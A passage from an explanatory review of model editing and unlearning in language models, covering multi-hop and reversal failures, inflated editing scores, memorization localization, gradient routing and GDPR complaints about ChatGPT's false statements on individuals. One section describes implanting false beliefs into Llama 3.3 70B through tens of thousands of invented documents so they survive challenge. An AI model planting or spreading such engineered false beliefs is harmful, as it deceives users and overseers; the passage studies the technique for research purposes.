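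GPT-2 and the first LLaMA are now outdated, and ROME's scores rose with model size. The problem persists in newer models, though researchers disagree about which part is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences, such as the one in the first row, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies two-step questions. The table suggests that the hardest part depends on the editing method, since ROME did worst on logical consequences and MEND did worst on two-step questions.

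### Questions that need two facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied questions that combine several facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. Their main dataset has over 9,000 edits, or sets of edits, that introduce false facts, each with a question that links two to four facts. They kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly.

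| GPT-J | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the combined question | Answers it when reasoning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model, in the first row, could recall every fact but still failed to combine them in most cases, so there is no reason to expect an edited model to score near 100 percent. But editing lowered the score much further. After ROME's edits, the model can have answered at most 9 percent of the combined questions, even among the chains whose facts it could all recall.

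The way ROME works suggests a reason. Suppose an edit gives Sunak a different wife. A question about the prime minister's wife doesn't contain his name, so the model must first identify him, and by then its computation may already be past the edited layer. Writing out the steps puts "Rishi Sunak" into the text, where the edit can take effect. This would explain why step-by-step answers more than doubled ROME's score but did not help the unedited model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) accordingly separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second, and tries edits at different layers, though still in GPT-J.

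Zhong and colleagues proposed storing the new facts as text outside the model. Their program has the model split a question into parts and checks each partial answer against the stored facts. This approach did far better than any of the methods that change weights.

### Facts that work in one direction

The editing method may not have caused the edited model's failure to name the Eiffel Tower as a tower in Rome, because ordinary training can produce the same failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented people with unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", wrote 30 versions of each statement and trained GPT-3 on them. They then gave the model a description and asked for the name. GPT-3 was right 96.7 percent of the time when the training text had also put the description first, but never when the text had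 put the name first. In the latter case, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

Real facts showed a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but when given the parent, it named the child in only 33 percent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given only her name. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to give little information about private individuals, but Llama 1 models without any such training had the same weakness.

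The models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but training on "A is B" had not stored "B is A". A database can look up a triple by its subject or its object, while a network may need to learn each direction separately, and an engineer may need to edit each one separately.

These scores are from 2023, and the effect depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. One-way storage thus results from learning from left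 to right, not from a limit of neural networks.

### How editing scores came out too high

Even on the edited question itself, methods do worse than their published scores suggest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used edits to correct questions that a model had got wrong, and then let it answer freely. Six methods averaged 38.5 percent on Llama 2 7B, compared with the roughly 96 percent that earlier work had reported. The researchers attribute the difference to four practices:

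- Tests repeated the prompt used for the edit, without the instructions that usually come before a question.
- Under "teacher forcing", the test supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer. A model that would have started with the wrong word was still asked only for the next one.
- An answer earned partial credit for each matching token.
- The test cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.

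The table removes these practices one after another for Llama 3 8B.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four practices | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Also no teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Also no partial credit (another model judges the answer) | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Also no cut-off | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

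The cut-off had the largest effect. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, but then kept repeating his name. Another produced the expected "April 1st", followed by the claim that this day ends at noon on April 2nd.

The stricter scores are also biased, because a model that repeats Röntgen's name has learned the fact even though its answer is bad. So 55.6 percent is a fair estimate of how often a ROME edit yields a usable reply, but it probably underestimates how often the edit changes the fact. The average of 38.5 percent also includes GRACE, a method that scored 1.2 percent and stores its edits in an added module, leaving the original weights unchanged.

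### After a thousand edits

A company that corrected its model in this way would have to do so repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases as edits accumulate. At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and some of its other abilities. Then it suddenly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one at a time, to each of three models. ROME and MEMIT then scored at most 0.2 percent in all three. Fine-tuning kept between 23 and 53 percent of the edits, but the fine-tuned models answered at most about 20 percent of unrelated questions correctly. On Llama 3 8B, they also tried making the edits in batches. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, but neither MEMIT nor fine-tuning reached 30 percent on 1,000 edits.

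AlphaEdit, a later method, delays the model's collapse until after several thousand edits. But its high scores come from CounterFact's lenient scoring, and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

The usual checks can also miss many side effects, because they test facts of the same kind as the edited ones. Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to the model OLMo 2, using different texts to estimate which keys to protect. The edited model solved 35.2 percent of school mathematics problems when they used Wikipedia and 48.5 percent when they used a sample of the model's own training text. It scored about 77 percent on a test of everyday common sense in both cases, so that test would not have revealed the difference.

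### What ought to follow from an edit

All tests of ripple effects depend on someone knowing which answers should change, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Editing is supposed to leave a model with consistent knowledge, which makes it a case of belief revision, and philosophers have debated for decades how a rational person should revise beliefs. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also provides less information than a person would have, because it comes without a source or explanation. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether both are now American, both Canadian or both something else.

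One example in RippleEdits changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian marchioness. Nobody can say what else would be true if they were married, including which century each of them would have lived in.

Editing a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves open how it got there. Someone may have moved it, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there. Whether visitors to the Paris World's Fair of 1889 saw it depends on which of these happened, but in both cases the tower is now in Italy and the nearby river is the Tiber. So a complete list of the edit's consequences is impossible, but a model that puts the tower in both Rome and France is still wrong. A test can fairly include the questions that have the same answer in every reasonable story and leave out the rest.

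To get a precise standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which one property makes another more or less likely. Where people studied, for instance, affects their occupation. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens about this world. They also calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, would conclude from the same text and the edit:

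*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | school) × *P*(school),

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 60 percent of one school's graduates become producers, but only 10 percent of another's. If an edit moves someone from the first school to the second with near certainty, the probability that she is a producer should fall from about 0.6 to about 0.1.

The edited model always gave the new school. When the reasoner's best answer about the second property changed, the model matched it only 1 percent of the time, down from 97 percent before the edit. For example, the model's answer for Grace Stone Coates's occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

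This result is less damning than it looks, because the standard fits the artificial world better than the real one. In the artificial world, each sentence about a person's occupation is a random draw that depends on the school, so the reasoner infers the occupation from the school alone. A real reader who had seen Coates described as a producer many times probably wouldn't conclude that she was a politician after learning that she went to a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose other Bayesian models. Their standard is exact, but people can still disagree about what should follow from an edit, because that depends on the model chosen.

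### Teaching a model a whole story

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deal with the missing context by writing it. For each of 24 false claims, they described in several paragraphs a world in which it is true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept each claim:

- They wrote 20 persuasive instructions for the prompt and used the best one.
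- They split the description into single statements and wrote them into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They measured "belief depth" by how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they trained simple classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, and checked whether the classifiers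 labeled the claim true or false.

AlphaEdit did badly on all three, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the others. Models given a claim in their prompt used it in their tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Most claims taught through documents survived such challenges, and the models even argued back. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the claims taught through documents.

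The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which can only link a short subject to a short object. A statement such as "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52%–48%" is hard to fit into that form. Shortening the subject to "the amendment" makes it ambiguous, but keeping the details makes the key less distinct. Still, when the researchers gave AlphaEdit many more versions of each statement, its results didn't consistently improve.

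Training on documents also failed when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training worked less well on claims to which the original model had assigned a lower probability. A stricter classifier could still distinguish most implanted claims from real facts, except for the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training. Some models also brought up the new claim unprompted. For example, one mentioned an ALS drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and putting a special marker at the start of each document reduced this.

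The variety of the documents mattered more than how much of the model the training changed. Training with added matrices of rank one, as simple as the one in a ROME edit, also worked well if the model went through the documents ten times. When the researchers trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. ROME needs only one sentence, while a claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Writing the full set of 40,000 documents cost about 80 dollars.

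### A changed answer or loosely connected knowledge

One explanation for the failures is that an edit changes the model's response but not the underlying knowledge. Holmov and colleagues trained masks that brought back most of the original answers, which supports this explanation. But if nothing else had changed, an edited model should have answered the other questions as before. In RippleEdits, its answers mostly became evasive or confused, and it lost facts about Prince's mother that were unrelated to the edit.

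Another explanation is that the model's knowledge was never well connected. An unedited model may place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, in France and near the Seine because all three facts appeared in its training text, without deriving any from the others. Changing one then gives no reason to expect the others to change. This fits the reversal curse and GPT-J's trouble with combined questions before any edit. It also fits the small model in Hase and colleagues' artificial world, which gave inconsistent probabilities to statements and their negations even before editing. It explains why varied documents help, since they spell out many of the consequences one by one.

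It can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on documents about the inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, a question several steps away from the claim. So training can connect a new fact to old ones to some extent, which weight edits mostly fail to do. A model's use of an edited fact should be compared with its use of facts it learned in training. GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the combined questions correctly before editing, and ROME's edits reduced that score by about four fifths.

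## Locating and removing memorized passages

Copyright claims usually concern word-for-word text, which ROME was not designed to edit. ROME changes the answer attached to a subject, and a page of *Harry Potter* has no single subject and answer. To remove the page, an engineer would have to find and disable whatever part of the model produces it. Nobody knows where a model stores a passage it learned in ordinary training, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right place.

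### Planting text in chosen weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia stored text in weights they had chosen. They took models trained on older text and 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of the rows *w*ᵢ in the MLP layers and trained only those rows until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether localization methods could identify the neurons that belong to those rows.

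This injection test has a known but artificial answer. The researchers also ran a deletion test on passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, including poems, software licences and contact details. They switched off the neurons that a method selected and counted how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. Retraining the selected neurons would have been a weaker test, because an edit can succeed even in the wrong place, and switching neurons off leaves much less freedom to produce a new behaviour.

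They compared five methods. Integrated Gradients is the method Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons. Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the passage, and Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which makes networks smaller. Both train a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while keeping the model able to reproduce the passage.

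The table shows results for Pythia 6.9B, on which the researchers did not run Zero-Out. They had planted each sentence in 0.1 percent of the rows, and each method selected 0.5 percent of the neurons. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell after the researchers switched off those neurons.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
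|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the pruning methods did best on both tests. Chang and colleagues conclude that the tests rank the methods consistently, but Activations found more of the planted neurons than Integrated Gradients and erased less of the naturally memorized text. The same happened with the smaller Pythia model. Rows chosen at random may not resemble the places where ordinary training stores a passage, so a method's success at finding planted text only imperfectly predicts its success at finding naturally memorized text.

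The injection test also does not measure damage to other passages. Hard Concrete did the most such damage and Integrated Gradients the least, partly because Hard Concrete erased more of the target. When Hard Concrete switched off only 0.1 percent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages, a balance about as good as Integrated Gradients achieved. In the smaller Pythia model, however, Integrated Gradients did less damage for a similar amount of erasure.

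In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses. The same happened among famous lines from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method failed to find the neurons specific to one passage, or no such neurons exist because the model uses the same ones for related passages. Chang and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct. If the neurons are shared, a company that removed one song's lyrics this way could also damage the model's recall of other songs.

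The passages were also spread across layers. When the researchers switched off about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, choosing a few from each of 47 layers erased much more of a passage than taking them all from any single layer except the lowest. Switching off that many neurons in the lowest layer also severely affected other passages.

### Natural text and random text

The difficulty of removing a memorized passage seems to depend on how much it resembles other text. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times each. In a second version, they added a string of random tokens to each of those 100 stories. They then used pruning and Integrated Gradients to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorization.

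Integrated Gradients removed the random strings very effectively but was less effective on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the stories harmed the model's predictions of new text more than removing the strings did. This makes sense if the model reproduces a story partly with the same mechanisms it uses to write any story. Reproducing "once upon a time" requires little that is specific to one text, whereas the model has to learn a random string token by token. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training favours solutions that reuse general features in this way.

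Many researchers have tested removal on random strings, and they may therefore overestimate how well a method will work on a novel. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge earlier successes with personal details and with passages that have a distinctive trigger. A phone number is more like a random string than a paragraph of fiction is, so it may be easier to isolate.

Some evidence suggests that memorized text is also concentrated in parts of the attention layers, which Chang and colleagues did not examine. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) separates memorized text that a model can guess from text that it has to recall, and traces both to particular regions of the attention weights. These regions are short-range connections in the last layers. They control the exact wording but do not necessarily hold the whole passage.

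### Loss curvature

Another approach looks for the weights that models use for recitation in general, without targeting a particular passage. It uses the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when a model gives the actual next token a low probability. If shifting the weights slightly in some direction makes the loss on a passage rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. Earlier research had linked high curvature to memorized examples, whose prediction depends on the weights having very particular values.

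Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged the curvature over many texts and found that directions used for memorization then have low curvature instead of high, because each serves only a few passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and zero for 999 other texts, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts, so its average is 1.

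To find such directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. For each MLP weight matrix *W*, they recorded the input vectors *x* and the gradients *g*, which measure how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. Let *A* be the average of *x x*ᵀ and *G* the average of *g g*ᵀ. Let *v*ⱼ be the eigenvectors of *A*, with eigenvalues *μ*ⱼ, and *u*ᵢ the eigenvectors of *G*, with eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of rank-one pieces:

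*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*W v*ⱼ.

The average curvature along each piece is roughly *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ, which is large when inputs often point along *v*ⱼ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along *u*ᵢ. The researchers sorted the pieces by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest.

Memorized passages and other text were only partly separated, since both activated the upper and lower directions, but in different proportions. At the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the lower half of the directions 23.1 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 percent more strongly.

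Deleting the low-curvature pieces suppressed recitation of passages that nobody had singled out far more than BalancedSubnet did, and it left the model better at predicting ordinary text. BalancedSubnet is a recent method that needs examples of the text to remove. After the deletion, the model was worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in the prompt. A company could use this edit to make a model recite less overall, but not to remove only one author's book.

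A related measure, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, has a similar limit in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this curvature can show when a model starts to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Better localization would help with removal only if it matters which weights an engineer changes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The model was meant to unlearn a tenth of them (the forget set) and keep the rest (the retain set). These are short facts rather than long passages, but the logic of the experiment applies to both.

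They began with three existing localization methods. Each selected a tenth of the rows in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the researchers unlearned the forget set by changing only those rows. A random tenth gave better results than any of the three. This could simply mean that the methods had picked the wrong rows, so the researchers set up a case in which they knew the right ones:

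1. They trained the whole model on the retain set. The result served as the ideal, a model that had never seen the forget set.
2. They chose a tenth of the rows at random and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from it was therefore in this target region.
3. They chose another random tenth from outside the target region.
4. Starting from the same model each time, they unlearned the forget set by changing either the target region or the other one.

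Stronger unlearning usually also removes more of the knowledge a model should keep, so a comparison at a single strength can mislead. The researchers blended the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions, from none of the change to all of it. For each blend, they measured how much of an answer they had to supply before the model could complete the rest, for the forget set and the retain set. They plotted forgetting against retention and calculated the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

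The experiments used four unlearning methods. WGA directly lowers the probability of the old answers. NPO treats those answers as examples to avoid, and DPO does the same but also trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". RMU pushes the hidden states for the unwanted text towards a random direction.

| Method | Llama, target region | Llama, other region | OLMo, target region | OLMo, other region |
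|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Changing the wrong region worked about as well as changing the target region. Neither was consistently better, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The result was the same with invented personal records, including phone numbers and email addresses, where changing the target region scored 0.482 and changing the wrong region scored 0.473.

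All four methods train only on the model's final behaviour, and such training might fail to take advantage of the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each region to make every MLP layer's output match that of the ideal model from step 1. Even then, training the wrong region came about as close to the ideal model as training the right one.

This result for unlearning matches what Hase and colleagues found for editing, and the likely reason is the same. Later layers receive only a sum, so changes to other rows can cancel what the target region still adds.

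But the weights differ. When the researchers changed only the other region, the rows that had learned the forget set kept exactly the values they had after training. Anyone who knew which rows had changed could restore the old answers by undoing the change. Lee and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, which cannot reveal this difference.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found signs that location matters when removing memorized information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, and confined the details of each group of people to a known 5 percent of the individual weights in most layers. Existing unlearning methods barely targeted those weights. On a measure of targeting where 0.5 is no better than chance, the best of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. It still suppressed the addresses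 almost as well as a method that was given the right weights.

The researchers then retrained the models on other people's details, which can bring deleted facts back. Afterwards, the method that was given the right weights to change leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone and licence numbers, it did no better than SimNPO. It also used a different training objective from the other methods, so the location may not explain its whole advantage. A fairer test would apply the same objective to the right region and to a wrong one, as Lee and colleagues did, and then retrain both models.

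Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) still see promise in choosing the location well, and report strong results from combining existing unlearning methods with an improved way of selecting which weights to change. As with edits, knowing the location helps only if changing the chosen weights works better than changing randomly selected ones.

A weakness of both controlled experiments is that they confined knowledge to a region by freezing the other weights, while ordinary training lets it spread wherever it reduces the loss. Lee and colleagues caution that their finding may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to confine sensitive data this way on purpose, choosing its location before training.

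### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each text can shift every weight. A developer can restrict this by adding a mask to the update:

*θ*ᵢ ← *θ*ᵢ − *η m*ᵢ ∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ.

Here *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *L* is the loss on the current text, and *η* is the step size. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 if training on this text may change the weight and 0 otherwise.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply such masks to the signals that travel backwards through the network during training. To prepare a model for later removal, they proceed in three steps:

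1. Expand: they add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Route: they train the model from scratch and steer what it learns from selected tokens in the unwanted text into the extra neurons.
3. Ablate: they delete those neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. They compared it with filtering those stories out before training. Filtering was more robust when the developer had labelled every forest story, but gradient routing removed more when some unlabelled ones remained in the data. The researchers attribute this to "absorption". Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests.

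But the model performed worse on the stories it should keep, and the decline grew with the amount of routed text. The largest language model tested had 0.7 billion parameters, and the routed text consisted of 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss on ordinary text more than on virology text. After a short repair and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level for virology and only 0.03 above it for ordinary text.

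### Memorization sinks

When Ghosal and colleagues tried a similar mask on repeated passages, the general neurons no longer learned anything from them, so the model predicted new text less well. The general neurons had also come to depend on the memorization neurons during training, so deleting those made the model even worse.

Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets general neurons learn from every text. Each text also has an identifier that switches on its own set of additional neurons, the sinks, only when the model trains on that text. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

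The passage could still end up in the general neurons, since they are trained on it too. The method relies on models partly forgetting a passage while they train on others. The exact wording fades from the general neurons between repetitions, but stays in the sinks because no other text overwrites them. Over many repetitions, it should build up in the sinks. Maini had earlier contained the memorization of mislabelled examples using neurons assigned in advance.

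The researchers tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on comparable new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap, and the models predicted new text as well as conventionally trained ones. Some of the memorization remained in the general neurons. The method also needs an identifier for every text. It tolerated errors in up to 10 percent of the identifiers, but a developer would still have to recognize most copies of a song, even under different titles and on different web pages.

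### Selective gradient masking

Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic developed a variant of gradient routing that deals with the dependence between neurons. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer for an unwanted subject. How they train depends on the label of each text:

- If the text is about the unwanted subject, the whole model processes it, but only the reserved weights change.
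- If it is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model processes it. The rest of the network thereby learns to work without them.
- If the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The main test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. At the same general performance, this model predicted biology articles less well than models trained without those articles. Filtering out whole articles misses the biology in an article about, say, a chemist, while masking can still direct some of it to the reserved weights. After removal, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned it through RMU. Training with masking took about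 5 to 6 percent more computation than standard training to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept because frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than the ones they tested. In a separate experiment with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled text leaked into the general weights as the models grew. It is unknown whether this trend continues at hundreds of billions of parameters. They removed a broad subject and a language, which is a different task from removing one novel from a model trained on thousands of them.

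### Models already in use

These three methods can't repair an existing model because they control each update from the start of training. By the end of ordinary training, the updates from a passage have mixed with those from everything else. A company could train the model again with one of these methods, but then it could also leave the passage out of the data. Masking would be worth the extra cost mainly if the company expected to miss some copies of the passage when removing it from the data. Shilov and colleagues mention a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that works after training by moving unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons.

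Gradient routing and selective masking also require a developer to decide beforehand what people might later want removed. A developer can do this for virology, but can't reserve neurons for a private citizen who asks, two years after the model's release, to have her phone number removed. Memorization sinks avoid this problem because they separate repeated text regardless of its subject. However, a phone number that appears only once or twice in the training data may never build up in a sink.

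## Requests to correct or delete facts about a person

The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false information about a person in ChatGPT's answers, one about a date of birth and the other about a murder that never happened. Both rely on the GDPR's principle of accuracy, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Regulators have not decided either case.

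### A wrong date of birth

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong answer when users asked for a public figure's birthday. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it had about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts containing his name, but this would also block all other information about him. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he is the complainant.

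OpenAI was right that a filter on a name is crude, as ChatGPT's users saw when the name "David Mayer" ended every conversation in which it came up. A narrower filter could block only answers that contain both the name and a date, but it would miss answers like "he turned 40 last spring". OpenAI's claim that correction was impossible went too far, because editing methods could already change single answers in open models, though with side effects.

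noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024. It asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI answer the request for access and to impose a fine. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records little progress. The authority tried to broker a settlement in May, and in June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone. By January 2025 it was with a complaints unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission, since OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Ireland. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still gave it as pending in autumn 2026.

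### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, reproduced in a complaint by noyb (2025), was that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But the answer also correctly placed him in Trondheim and gave him three sons.

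Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. On 20 March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. noyb also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and looking for ways to reduce hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up.

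By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked about a person, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that it no longer called Holmen a murderer. The Irish regulator has since taken over as lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, with no entry in its log after June 2025.

### Whether there is a stored falsehood to correct

noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that could have inspired the murder story, as Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports. The model probably made it up while answering. Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), treat this as the defining feature of hallucinations, which are new content and not copies of wrong training data. If they are right about Holmen, his name has no false entry in the weights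 that an engineer could replace. The weights only make some story about a Norwegian of that name probable, and this time the story was a murder.

One could test this by asking the same question many times in new conversations. A model that has learned a falsehood should keep repeating it, while one that is inventing an answer might describe the same person as a murderer, then a footballer, then a professor. Reporters at The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb told them that the accusation had also appeared in other users' accounts, but provided no evidence.

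The true details may have come from the weights or from earlier in the same chat, where Holmen had asked about his brother. noyb has not released the full conversation, so it is unclear which. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory feature was off. This rules out earlier chats as the source, but the model could still use earlier messages in the same chat.

ChatGPT's error about Schrems's birthday could be of either kind. If the model always gives the same wrong date, its weights favour that date and an edit could target it, though the date may still be a consistent guess. If the dates vary, the best correction may be to train the model to say that it doesn't know.

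An invented statement can still be personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen say this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and the answer about Holmen reads like a news report. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT found that such transparency is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle, though it helps users avoid misreading the output (quoted on slides by Digitalakademie BW, 2024).

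At least one copy of the accusation was in storage when noyb filed the complaint, in Holmen's saved conversation. OpenAI can delete that conversation like any other database record. According to noyb, OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so a later model could learn the invented murder from the saved text and store it in its weights.

### Five possible responses

The table lists what a company can do, from the least to the most thorough change to the model.

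| Response | What it changes | What it leaves | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The text that reaches the user | The weights, and what the model produces before filtering | Try other wordings, spellings and languages, and run the model without the filter |
| Search at answer time | The text the model reads before it answers | The weights | Ask again with search switched off |
| Weight edit | The answer to one question | Other routes to the old answer | Reword the question and examine the hidden states |
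| Unlearning | Weights in part or all of the model, until it stops giving the unwanted answers | Possibly the information itself | Retrain on some of the removed facts and test the others |
| Retraining without the data | All the weights | Anything that other documents state or imply, and copies of the old model | Search the new training data and test the new model |

Only the company can make some of these checks on a commercial model, because an outsider can't tell a model that has lost a fact from one whose filter successfully blocks it.

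Letting a model search the web can correct a fact more fully than editing its weights, because models infer a fact's consequences better when the fact is in the prompt than when it has been edited in. But if the web has no page about a private person, the model may still answer from its weights, and if the page is wrong, the model may repeat the error.

An edit suits Schrems's complaint, which has a subject, a relation and a correct answer. Holmen's complaint is harder to fix this way because "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" has no single right answer to write in. An engineer could make the model say it doesn't know him, but might need separate edits for questions about his sons or about crimes in Trondheim.

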